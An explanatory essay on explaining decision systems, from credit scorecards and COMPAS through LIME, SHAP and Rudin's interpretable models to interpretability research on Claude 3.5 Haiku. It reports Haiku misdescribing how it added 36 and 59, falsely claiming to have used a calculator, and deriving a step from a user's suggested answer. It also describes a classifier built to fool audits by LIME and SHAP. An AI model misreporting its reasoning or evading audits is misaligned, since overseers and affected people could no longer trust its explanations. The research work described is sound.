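A scorecard is easy to read because it treats each input separately, but doing so may be wrong. Heavy credit use might matter much more for someone who has just missed a payment. A decision tree can represent this because it is a series of yes-or-no questions in which each answer determines the next question. The first might be whether an applicant uses more than 70 percent of her limit. If she does, the next might be whether she has paid late in the past year, and if she has, the lender refuses her. That path is a readable trace, much like one of MYCIN's rules, but it has no points for ranking the two conditions.

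Trees become unreadable when they grow too large, but there is no agreed limit. A tree four questions deep has at most 16 endings and fits on a page, while one ten questions deep can have 1,024. An applicant could still follow the ten answers that led to her refusal, but someone who wanted to know how the bank generally treats late payments might have to search through more than a thousand questions. A reasonable test of readability is whether a person can predict the tree's result for a new case without running it.

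Generalised additive models keep the scorecard's sum but replace each weighted input with a curve:

ln(odds) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

A scorecard is the special case in which every curve is a step function. In the worked example, reducing credit use from 80 to 70 percent of the limit adds 20 points, but reducing it further to 30 percent adds nothing, whereas a smooth curve would reward every reduction. A reader can read an applicant's contribution off each curve and rank the reasons using either of the earlier comparisons. This works for a dozen curves but becomes tedious for a hundred. It gets harder much sooner if the model also includes a term for every pair of inputs, because 4 inputs make 6 pairs but 30 make 435.

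How easily a model can be explained depends on more than its number of parts. Even a sum of 500 small trees is an additive model if each tree uses only one input, because the trees for each input add up to a single curve. When trees mix inputs, they no longer reduce to one curve per input, and there is no obvious way to say how much each input contributed.

Shanklin and colleagues give an example of how this can affect a refusal notice. A short credit history and high credit use together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has this effect alone. Late payments add 3 on their own, and recent applications for credit add 2.5. Shapley values, a common way to divide up such effects, split the 4 equally, 2 each, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and recent applications. Yet correcting either half of the pair would lower the log-odds by the full 4, more than correcting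 either reason in the notice. If the applicant's file had the wrong figure for credit use, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

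## COMPAS: explaining a closed statistical model from outside

American courts and parole boards have used a program called COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) to estimate how likely a person is to break the law again. Its maker, Equivant, formerly Northpointe, treats the program's weights as a trade secret. Outsiders therefore can't show how a score adds up, as a bank with a scorecard can for a refused applicant, and have to explain it using only the program's inputs and outputs.

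Most of those facts come from a 137-item questionnaire. COMPAS turns them into scores from 1 to 10. Stanford Rewired's *Data and Discretion* lists scores of 1 to 4 as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. ProPublica's 2016 investigation *Machine Bias* reported that judges in nine states, including Arizona and Wisconsin, received the results of such risk assessments during sentencing.

The company has published the form of its calculation without the weights. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, reproduce the formula for the risk of violent crime:

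raw score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocation and education + w₅ × history of noncompliance

The last three inputs are subscores calculated from the questionnaire. The program then converts the raw score to the 1-to-10 scale by comparing it with scores from a local population. By this description, COMPAS is a scorecard whose point values are hidden. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguishes black boxes that are too complicated for anyone to follow from those that are merely secret, and places COMPAS in the second group.

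### One wrong answer

The secrecy made it very hard for Glenn Rodríguez to contest an error. *Code of Silence*, a 2017 Washington Monthly article by the lawyer Rebecca Wexler, describes his case. He had spent 26 years in prison in New York for taking part, at 16, in an armed robbery that left a man dead. By July 2016, he had gone a decade without a disciplinary infraction and had a job and a home waiting for him. The parole board refused to release him, citing his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct.

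Rodríguez found a mistake in his assessment. Question 19 asks the official filling in the form whether the prisoner appears to have "notable disciplinary issues", and the official had ticked yes. Without the weights, Rodríguez couldn't show that this answer had affected his score, so he compared results with other prisoners. One man's answers differed from his only on question 19. Another man was reassessed with that answer changed from yes to no, and his score fell from 8 to 1.

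If the misconduct score is a weighted sum like the formula above, changing one answer moves the raw total by the same amount for everyone, so the other man's result is strong evidence of how that answer affected Rodríguez's score. It doesn't show exactly how far his score would have dropped on the ten-point scale, because that depends on his original raw score.

The prison's rehabilitation coordinator agreed in writing that the answer should change, but nobody produced a new score, so Rodríguez went back to the board in January 2017 with the old one. Because he couldn't explain how the error had affected the score, he had to argue for release despite it. He won parole and left prison in mid-May, according to Wexler's *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017).

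Such errors are probably common. Rudin points out that if officials get 1 percent of entries wrong, more than half of all assessments will contain at least one mistake. With 137 entries and independent errors, the share is 1 − 0.99¹³⁷, or about 75 percent. Most of these mistakes may not matter, but a prisoner who finds one has no way to tell whether it does.

The courts have not forced the company to reveal more. A Wisconsin court sentenced Eric Loomis to six years after COMPAS rated him high risk, and he suspected that the program had counted his sex against him. The state's supreme court refused him access to the program on trade secret grounds (Chan, 2024), and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

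### ProPublica's model of COMPAS

Journalists at ProPublica made the best-known attempt to find out from outside what COMPAS does. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes their aim as measuring the program's accuracy and testing it for bias against certain groups. Using records from Broward County, Florida, they fitted a model that predicted people's COMPAS scores from race, age, criminal history and sex. Race still made a difference after they controlled for the other factors, and they concluded that being Black leads to a higher score.

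If ProPublica's model is treated as an account of what COMPAS calculates, it is a surrogate, a simple model fitted to imitate another one in order to explain it. A surrogate can predict the scores well and still misdescribe how the program produces them. Rudin and her co-authors argue that ProPublica's model does misdescribe this, because ProPublica assumed the wrong relationship between age and the score.

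An invented example shows how such a mistake can make race appear to affect a score that does not use it. Suppose a score depends only on age and gives 8 points at 20, 2 points at 30 and 2 points at 40. In one group, half the people are 20 and half are 40. In the other, everyone is 30. Both groups have an average age of 30, so a model that corrects for age with a straight line makes no adjustment between them. But the first group averages 5 points and the second 2, so the model attributes the 3-point difference to group membership.

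To see how COMPAS treats age, Rudin and colleagues studied people with no earlier arrests. If such a person also has the lowest value on every subscore, nobody of the same age should have a lower raw score. Under the published formula, these lowest scores should form a straight line when plotted against age. They formed a curve, so the company's description of COMPAS appears to be wrong. After subtracting this curve from the scores, the researchers found that COMPAS does not necessarily depend on race, except through age and criminal history.

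ProPublica's critics can conclude only that COMPAS does not necessarily depend on race. They lacked all 12 of the questionnaire items on work and education and all 10 on substance abuse, and they acknowledge that only the company could verify their reconstruction. So neither ProPublica nor its critics have established whether or how COMPAS scores depend on race.

Even a formula without race would not settle whether COMPAS is fair, because age and criminal history are correlated with race in the Broward data. Rudin and her co-authors found that a model using only age is as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's definition. A lawyer would need the formula to show that the program takes race as an input, but could use the scores and later arrests to show that its errors fall more heavily on Black defendants.

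### LIME and SHAP

ProPublica's surrogate covered all defendants at once, whereas two widely used methods, LIME and SHAP, explain a single output. Users can apply either method without knowing how the model works, as long as they can run it on new inputs, which Rodríguez could not do with COMPAS. Both methods give each input a number, called an attribution, for how much it contributed to the output.

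LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, fits a small surrogate around one case. It creates many artificial cases by randomly changing the inputs, runs the black box on all of them, and gives more weight to those that resemble the original. It then fits a linear model g to the results by minimising

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), with the sum running over all artificial cases z

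Here f(z) is the black box's output, π(z) is the weight for closeness, and Ω(g) is a penalty that limits the number of terms in the linear model g, whose coefficients are the explanation.

LIME's explanation depends on how far the artificial cases stray from the real one. The refused credit applicant, for example, was using 80 percent of her limit. Her bank's scorecard gives 30 points for using just under 70 percent of the limit and 10 for using just over. If LIME samples only values between 75 and 85 percent, every artificial applicant gets 10 points and credit use appears not to matter. If it samples values evenly from 60 to 100 percent, with equal weight, the fitted line falls by about 0.56 points for each additional percentage point of the limit used. Neither line shows that she would gain 20 points at once by getting down to 70 percent. Slack (2022) lists this sensitivity as LIME's main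 disadvantage and adds that it is hard to tell when an explanation is good.

SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) compares the case with a reference group of other people. It borrows a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. With n inputs, the attribution for input j is

φ(j) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)], with the sum running over all sets S of inputs that leave out j

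The term v(S) is the model's average output when the inputs in S have the person's values and the others take values from the reference group. The second bracket is the change in that average when j also takes the person's value. This change can depend on which inputs already have the person's values, so SHAP averages it over every order in which the inputs could switch to them. The first bracket is the share of those orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before j.

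On a scorecard, the order in which the inputs are switched makes no difference. The applicant got 35 points for late payments, and people who had just passed averaged 55. Switching that input to her value lowers the total by 20 whatever the other inputs are, so every term in the average is −20, and the attribution is too. Her attributions for the four inputs are −20, −12, +7 and +3, which add up to −22, her total minus the group's average. The bank could get the same numbers by subtracting the group's average points for each input from hers. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) give the general result for additive models in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, where each attribution is the value of that input's curve minus the curve's average.

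SHAP is needed for models that are not simple sums, but the usual version is weak there because it fills in missing inputs regardless of whether the combination makes sense. It may run the model on a 20-year-old with a 30-year credit history. LIME's random changes create equally implausible profiles.

### A racist classifier with harmless explanations

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, exploited this weakness to build a discriminatory model that appears harmless when someone uses LIME or SHAP to explain it. They began with a classifier f that decided by race alone. They also wrote a second classifier, ψ, that ignored race and decided by an irrelevant input, such as a column of random numbers. Then they created artificial people as LIME or SHAP would, and trained a detector to distinguish them from the real people in the data. The finished model combined the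 three parts:

e(x) = f(x) if the detector classifies x as real, and ψ(x) otherwise

The model still makes the racist decision for every real defendant. But LIME and SHAP rely mainly on artificial defendants, which the model classifies using the random numbers.

The researchers tested this on data about 6,172 defendants in the COMPAS records, 1,994 American communities and their crime rates, and 1,000 German credit applicants. In the credit data, the hidden input was the applicant's sex. Both methods correctly ranked race first when explaining the original racist classifier. After the researchers added the other parts, LIME ranked the irrelevant input first. SHAP was harder to fool and still sometimes ranked race first.

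The explanations accurately described how the model treats the artificial people, but they were meant to show how it treats real people. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* proposes a defence that checks whether the model's outputs on artificial cases are abnormal compared with those on similar cases. An auditor with the model's actual decisions would not need this defence, because a table of decisions by race would expose a classifier that uses only race. This supports a broader recommendation in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) that examiners should often test a system's decisions directly instead of its explanations.

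### Disagreement between methods

Even when nobody is cheating, different methods can give very different explanations, as Krishna and others reported in 2022. Bordt and colleagues applied four methods to the same model's prediction about one person's income. SHAP rated the first of 12 inputs as a strong contributor, whereas DiCE gave the most weight to the ninth. A company that has to explain a refusal could therefore try several methods and send the customer the explanation that is hardest to contest.

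This doesn't prove that any of the four is wrong. LIME estimates how the output changes near the case, while SHAP measures how the output differs from a group's average. The two rankings of the credit applicant's reasons also measured different things.

Bordt and colleagues also compared two models trained on the same diabetes data, a linear regression and a random forest (a combination of many decision trees). The models agreed on 94 percent of predictions, but their SHAP explanations differed even for a patient on whom they agreed. Faithful explanations may be expected to differ in such a case, since two models can reach the same answer in different ways, but this means neither explanation can be treated as a fact about diabetes.

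They also trained two classifiers on breast cancer data, one properly, to 96 percent accuracy, and another on random labels. The SHAP explanations of the two were hard to tell apart, which is a more worrying result for anyone who judges explanations by how sensible they look.

### What attributions cannot reveal

A SHAP attribution is also easy to misread as a prediction of how the output would change if the input changed. Suppose a model has a single input, its average output is 5, and its output for a particular person is 8. The attribution is +3 whether a slight increase in her input would raise the output or lower it.

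*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau and others, 2024) proves a much more general version of this. It applies to methods such as SHAP, whose attributions add up to the difference between the output and a baseline, and whose attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of the attributions for each. For sufficiently flexible models, such as neural networks, these methods can do no better than random guessing at questions such as whether increasing an input would increase the output. Someone who wants to know that can change the input and run the model again.

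Günther and colleagues asked whether a local explanation reveals anything about a model beyond the output it explains. They start with a set of models that might be in use, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth. Learning one person's output rules out some of them, and the explanation may rule out more. They call it informative if the remaining set is strictly less complex, as measured by its Rademacher complexity:

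R(F) = E [ max over f in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

To calculate R(F), one draws n random cases xᵢ, gives each a label σᵢ of +1 or −1 by coin toss, measures how well the best-fitting model in the set F matches the labels, and averages the result over many repetitions. If F is flexible enough to match any labels, one can't infer anything about other cases from knowing that F contains the true model.

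Whether an explanation is informative then depends on what the recipient already knows about the model:

| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Gradient** (the output's slope for each input) | any differentiable function | the slopes have a known limit, and so does the rate at which they change |
| **SHAP** | a decision tree of any depth, or a sum of one-input trees of any depth | the model is a tree with a known maximum depth |
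| **Anchor** (a rule that covers the case and mostly gives the same decision) | a tree of any depth, if the rule has exceptions | the tree has a known maximum depth, or the rule has no exceptions |
| **Counterfactual** (a changed case with the opposite decision) | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | the tree has a known maximum depth, or no closer case has the opposite decision |

The results assume that the inputs vary continuously. Where they rely on a maximum depth, n must also be large enough.

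The entry for sums of one-input trees is surprising, because SHAP recovers their contributions exactly. But if the model's curves might jump up and down without limit, a credit applicant could get correct attributions and still learn nothing about how the model would treat anyone else.

Günther and colleagues conclude that current local explanations are unsuitable for auditing and high-risk uses unless the developer also guarantees that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable for similar inputs. I think the theorems support a narrower conclusion. An applicant who asks why the bank refused her may not care about other people's cases, an objection they acknowledge. Every real decision tree also has a finite depth. If a bank discloses that its tree has at most 1,000 levels, SHAP becomes informative by their definition, though perhaps only slightly. They leave measuring how informative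 an explanation is to future work.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin concludes that organisations should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. She argues that a perfectly faithful explanation would equal the original model, so nobody would need the original. Any other explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the black box 90 percent of the time, a judge cannot tell whether the defendant in front of her is in the other 10 percent. An interpretable model avoids this problem because its calculation is the explanation, and such models are often just as accurate as black boxes.

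Her main example is a replacement for COMPAS. An algorithm called CORELS produced this list from the Broward County data:

- **If** the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- **Otherwise, if** the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- **Otherwise, if** the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- **Otherwise,** predict no arrest.

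CORELS searches for the list with the lowest value of

share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ at 0.01, a rule stays in the list only if it reduces errors by at least one percentage point. The search took less than a minute, and the resulting list's rates of correct and mistaken predictions on the Broward data are similar to those of COMPAS.

If a clerk recorded four prior offences for a 30-year-old man who had three, the man could see at once that the mistake had changed his prediction, without having to find another prisoner with the same answers. Anyone who reads the list can also see that being male can count against a person, and can object to that rule. Loomis could only suspect that COMPAS treated being male the same way.

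### How well the argument holds up

The claim that a perfect explanation equals the model is true of a surrogate meant to replace the whole model. Even then, a surrogate that matches every output may still work differently from the model, because two programs can produce the same outputs by different calculations. Rudin herself makes this point about surrogates that use race to imitate a model that doesn't use it.

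But an explanation of one decision can be true even if it leaves out most of the model. In an appendix, Rudin describes a lender with hundreds of rules, any one of which is enough for a refusal. One rule refuses anybody with a recent missed payment and a high share of overdue accounts, and an applicant who meets those conditions needs to see only that rule. Günther and colleagues' anchors without exceptions are rules of this kind for black boxes. "This model refuses everyone with more than four missed payments" could be completely true of a neural network and useful to the applicant. Someone still has to establish that the rule has no exceptions, which is easy for a lender that wrote it but hard for one that can only test a sample of cases.

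An explanation that is sometimes wrong can still be good enough for some purposes. Rudin describes a neural network for reading X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of machine rather than the patient's condition. She writes that even a post-hoc explanation would have exposed this. A developer looking for such faults can check a misleading clue with another test and lose only some time. Bordt and colleagues call this a cooperative context. They contrast it with adversarial contexts such as a refused loan, where the bank chooses the explanation and may prefer one that protects it. Rudin's objection is much stronger in adversarial contexts, which concern her most.

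Her claim about accuracy is well supported for data with meaningful columns, such as age and number of arrests. In a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, the organisers asked for a black box with an explanation, but interpretable models performed just as well. In her own work on New York's power grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 percent, and understanding the results helped her team correct the data. Her hypothesis for why this happens is that limited data usually allow many different models with about the same accuracy, and a large enough collection of them is likely to include a simple one. Even so, a particular problem may have no simple model that is as accurate.

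CORELS matches the accuracy of COMPAS with three rules, which shows that courts don't need a secret formula. But this is weak evidence of how simple models compare with the best complex ones, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and, according to its documentation, it would be interpretable if the company published the weights.

Rudin accounts for this uncertainty in her proposed remedy, which would forbid black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions only where an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require companies to report how well interpretable models perform on the same task. Either rule would put pressure on sellers of programs such as COMPAS, who now have little reason to look for a simple alternative they couldn't charge for.

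Her argument is much harder to apply to free text. She claims equal accuracy most firmly for structured data and acknowledges that the choice of algorithm matters more for images and speech. Even for images, she thinks some interpretability is possible without losing accuracy. Her example is a neural network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the picture with parts of training images, and it is about as accurate as the black box it came from. That result is for pictures, though, and in a letter to a parole board the meaning of a word depends on the words around it. "Remorse" means something different after "he shows" than after "he has never shown". The power grid project turned repair reports into columns that a simple model could use, and a parole board could do the same by recording whether each letter contains a job offer. But if a language model fills in that column, the scorecard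 explains only how the column affects the score, and a prisoner whose job offer the model missed is in the same position as Rodríguez.

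## Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59: an explanation that does not match the computation

Rudin proposes replacing black boxes with interpretable models, but nobody knows how to build an interpretable model that can answer questions in ordinary language. Checking a language model's reasons against its computation therefore requires looking inside the model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model the company had released in October 2024. They worked out how the model adds 36 and 59, then asked it how it had got the answer. It described the method children learn at school, which it had not used.

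Addition suits this kind of test because researchers can run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and see when each part of the model becomes active. They could not test every possible loan file this way.

### Building an attribution graph

In each layer of a language model, after attention brings in information from earlier tokens, a network of artificial neurons processes the numbers for each token separately. The neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. The usual theory is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it has to spread each concept over many of them.

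Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on the method, got around this by training a second network to imitate the neurons. It consists of features, units that are inactive most of the time and often respond to one recognisable concept, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. The version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active for an average token. Training minimises

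Σ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖² + λ × S, with the sum running over all layers ℓ

Here y(ℓ) is the output of the original neurons at layer ℓ, ŷ(ℓ) is the features' approximation of it, S is a penalty that grows as more features become active, and λ is the penalty's weight. Without the penalty, the approximation could be closer, but too many features would be active at once for anyone to follow.

Swapping the features in for the neurons produces what the researchers call a replacement model. It is a surrogate, like ProPublica's model of COMPAS, although it imitates every layer and not only the final output. For any one prompt, the researchers make two further adjustments. They add the remaining difference between ŷ and y back in as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret, and they fix attention at the values it had in the original run. The adjusted model then gives exactly the same output as Haiku on that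 prompt, and the influence of one feature on another becomes a simple product:

influence of s on t = activity of s × weight from s to t

The total input to a feature is the sum of these influences. An attribution graph shows them as lines running from the prompt's tokens through the active features to the output. Even a short prompt can produce millions of lines. A pruning program typically removes nine tenths of the nodes, which reduces what the graph explains by about a fifth. The researchers then group and label similar features by hand.

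As with any surrogate, a matching output doesn't prove that the graph describes Haiku, so the researchers treat each graph as a hypothesis. They test it by changing the activity of a group of features in the original model, usually by reversing its sign, and checking whether the later features and the answer change as the graph predicts. ProPublica could not run this kind of test on COMPAS.

### Two paths to 95

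The graph for 36 + 59 has two main parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer. Features for numbers near the two inputs activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which then activates features for a sum near 92.

The other path finds the last digit. It detects that the two numbers end in 6 and 9, and this combination activates a feature that promotes answers ending in 5. The researchers call this a lookup table feature because the model has in effect memorised the sums of single digits.

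The last layers combine the two results. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, so the estimate can be off by a few units and still lead to the right answer.

The researchers asked Haiku for the sum in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had got that, it replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens to make 9.

| | Haiku's explanation | The attribution graph |
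| --- | --- | --- |
| **Last digit** | 6 + 9 = 15, so write 5 | A number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5 |
| **Carrying** | Carry the 1 | No such step |
| **Tens** | 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 | The whole sum is somewhere near 92 |
| **Result** | Write 9 and 5 side by side | Choose the number near 92 that ends in 5 |

The explanation describes a correct way to add, but only its first step corresponds to something the model does. In the school method, you can't finish the tens until you know whether to carry a 1, whereas Haiku's estimate of the sum's size doesn't depend on the last digit. Haiku might have switched to the school method for the conversation, so Lindsey and colleagues made a second graph for that prompt and found the same features behind the answer.

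The interventions mostly confirmed the two paths. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit path broke down, but the features for a sum near 92 were largely unaffected. Haiku then confidently answered 98, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should likewise have produced 92, as if the model had added 6 to 6, but it answered 91. The researchers warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

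The lookup feature for 6 and 9 was also active in texts that contain no sum. One was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and adding 36 gives 1995, the year volume 36 appeared. The model used the feature to predict that year. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. These results make it much harder to dismiss the feature as a product of the researchers' labelling.

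Other groups have studied different models and also found methods unlike the one taught in school. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, by Kantamneni and Tegmark, reports that three mid-sized models represent each number as a position on a spiral and add by combining rotations, like moving the hand of a clock. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes how one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, splits a sum into remainders. For 6 + 8, it computes in parallel the answer's remainders when divided by 2, 5 and 10, which are 0, 4 and 4 and are consistent with 14. Goodfire's researchers call their account incomplete because they had to amplify these signals to many times their natural strength to change the model's answers. Ameisen and colleagues see their two paths as a coarse and a precise version of the clock method. The details are still unsettled, but none of these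 descriptions includes carrying a 1.

### Real, invented and reverse-engineered steps

Haiku explained its addition after giving the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer, but it can still be unfaithful. Lindsey and colleagues traced three examples of chain-of-thought reasoning and found that only one was faithful.

In the faithful example, Haiku needed the square root of 0.64. The graph contains features for the square root of 64, so the model carried out the step it wrote down.

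In the second example, Haiku needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly. It gave a number and claimed to have used a calculator, although it had no access to one. The graph shows no sign of a calculation. The researchers call this bullshitting, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making a claim without caring whether it is true. They can't rule out that their method missed some computation, such as favouring values near 1 and −1, where cosines most often fall.

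The third example uses the same cosine, but the user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5. According to the graph, Haiku divided the user's 4 by 5 to get 0.8, then presented that as the value of the cosine. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, Haiku's working consistently arrived at the new one. In the square-root problem, Haiku second-guessed itself when the user suggested a wrong answer, but always ended up with the right one.

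A reader who checked this step with a calculator might not have noticed that Haiku had derived it from the user's answer, because the cosine of 23,423 (in radians) is about 0.755, which rounds to Haiku's figure of 0.8. MYCIN also worked backwards from a goal, but only to decide which facts to look for, whereas Haiku worked backwards to the fact itself and reported it as a finding.

These three cases show that models give both faithful and unfaithful explanations, but not how common each is. Researchers have since planted hints in large numbers of prompts to estimate how often models' explanations leave out what influenced them.

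### What the graphs miss

The researchers estimate that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the published examples from these successes and describe them as evidence that a mechanism exists, but not as a guarantee that it operates elsewhere. In the chain-of-thought cases, they also started with a clear guess about what they would find, which an auditor looking for an unknown fault would not have.

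The replacement model is only a rough copy. Its normalised reconstruction error for Haiku is 21.7 percent. For a smaller, 18-layer research model, Ameisen and colleagues found that the replacement, without the error nodes, predicted the same next token as the original for half of a varied set of prompts that excluded the easiest predictions. When they changed a feature, the effects in the replacement and the original were fairly similar one layer later, but became less similar over further layers as errors built up.

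Because the method holds attention fixed, the graphs omit what the model works out through attention. When Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows that it says "B" because "B" is next to the correct option, but not how it identified 1945 as correct. For the same reason, the graph of the cosine problem doesn't show why Haiku used the user's answer. The graphs also leave out inactive features by default, so if a model approved a loan because the features that usually make it cautious were suppressed, the graph might not show it.

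The labels can be wrong too. The team at first took the lookup feature for 6 and 9 to be a feature for any sum ending in 5, because they were relying only on examples of text. They could correct the mistake by running all 10,000 sums, but there is no equivalent test for concepts such as "financial risk".

The work is also slow, taking a few hours of human effort for a prompt of only tens of words, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). No bank could do this for every refusal, and outsiders can't do it for Haiku without access to its internals. But they can use the method on openly available models, with software that Anthropic released two months later and announced in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Researchers from Anthropic and several other organisations have since published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a website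 for exploring such graphs.

These limits do little to make Haiku's account of its addition more plausible. For the account to be correct, the graph would have to omit a carrying step that produced the answer, yet interventions on the two paths it does show had largely the predicted effects. The limits matter more for the second cosine example, where the conclusion rests on not finding a calculation.

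### Why the model described the school method

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku learned to add and learned to explain addition in separate ways. Its training text contains many completed sums. To predict the token after "36+59=", the model needs a method that gives 95, and training strengthens whatever works. The text doesn't specify a method, and one that combines an estimate with a last digit may be easier to build from layers of neurons than one that carries the 1.

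The training text also contains explanations of addition from teachers, parents and textbooks, which describe carrying the 1. A model that has learned to predict such text will give the same explanation when someone asks how it added, regardless of how its layers computed the sum. People hardly ever write that they estimated 92 and picked the nearest number ending in 5, so training does little to make the model write that.

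Later training on people's preferences is unlikely to correct this mismatch, because raters don't see the computation. A rater would probably prefer an answer that described carrying to one that described the two paths. Marking down obviously false claims, such as the use of a calculator, might remove those claims without making the rest of the explanation more faithful.

The graph for 36 + 59 doesn't test this interpretation of the cause, but an experiment could. If explanations are unfaithful because training never compares them with the computation, adding that comparison should make them more faithful.

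### Training models to report on themselves

The comparison requires a decision process that the experimenters already know. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) created one by giving new preferences to OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. They invented 100 decision-makers, each with a different kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats. The two options in each choice differed on five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and the decision-maker picked the option with the higher weighted sum of those attributes.

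The experimenters drew the weights at random between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. They trained the models on 50 choices by each decision-maker but never showed them the weights. They then had the models make new choices and estimated the weights the models actually used with logistic regression, a method used to build credit scorecards.

In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. They measured the correlation between the reported and actual weights, where 1 means a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 means no linear relationship.

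| Correlation between reported and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Original models, guessing the trained models' weights** | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| **Models trained on the choices** | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| **After further training on accurate reports** | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first row makes the result convincing because the original models had the same general knowledge about flats, and it barely helped them guess the weights. For the last row, the experimenters showed the models the correct weights of half the decision-makers and tested them on the other half, so the models couldn't just repeat what they had seen.

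The benefit extended to preferences nobody had trained into the models. On 100 new kinds of choice, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because a model's ordinary preferences probably follow common sense, so the model could also use common sense to guess them well.

A correlation of 0.75 means the reports account for a little over half of the variation in the weights. That would be useful to a developer looking for a bias, but for an individual applicant the reported main reason could easily be the wrong one. The weights also describe how a model generally decides, whereas Haiku's explanation of 36 + 59 was about one computation. Plunkett and colleagues didn't test reports of that kind.

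In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-8B, an openly available model, multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: A". They ran each question again without the hint to see whether the hint had changed the answer. They then trained a copy of the model to predict, for each question, whether removing the hint would change the answer and what the new answer would be.

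The trained copy was completely right in 83 percent of cases, compared with 9 percent for the untrained model. The untrained model rarely predicted any change, although the experimenters had chosen the questions so that about half of the answers changed. When they trained a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, to make the same predictions about Qwen, it got only 58 percent right. They take Qwen's advantage as a sign of privileged access, meaning that a model can use information about its own workings better than other models can.

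The advantage was smaller when they altered Qwen's internal states directly and asked both models how this affected Qwen's output. Qwen answered correctly 64 percent of the time and Llama 54 percent. In a third task, a Llama model almost nine times larger, and more capable in general, did no better than the small one at describing what Llama's features respond to. Similarity between the explainer's internal states and those of the model it explains seems to help.

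The results support the idea that the missing comparison is part of the problem, but the experimenters can only train on questions they can already answer by another method, such as removing the hint. They also left the original model unchanged and trained a copy, so strictly speaking the copy is explaining what it was like before the training. Li and colleagues say that anyone using such reports in high-stakes settings must check them against more rigorous tests.

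### The comparison with people

A common reply to the addition case is that people also misreport how they reach their answers. The classic evidence comes from Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings, which were identical. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked for their reasons, none of them mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

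In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues described a related effect, choice blindness. They asked people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Participants missed most of the swaps and gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made, sometimes pointing to details that only the rejected face had. Claude Opus 4.1 did better in Lindsey's experiment with the planted word "bread", usually disowning a reply it had not chosen.

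Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often don't observe the causes of their behaviour and instead fall back on shared ideas about what would cause it, so a stranger could have given the same reasons. Haiku's account is similar, since carrying the 1 is a shared idea about how to add. This suggests that, for both people and models, a report should count as self-knowledge only if it is better than an outsider's guess. Plunkett and colleagues' original models and Li and colleagues' Llama served as the outsiders.

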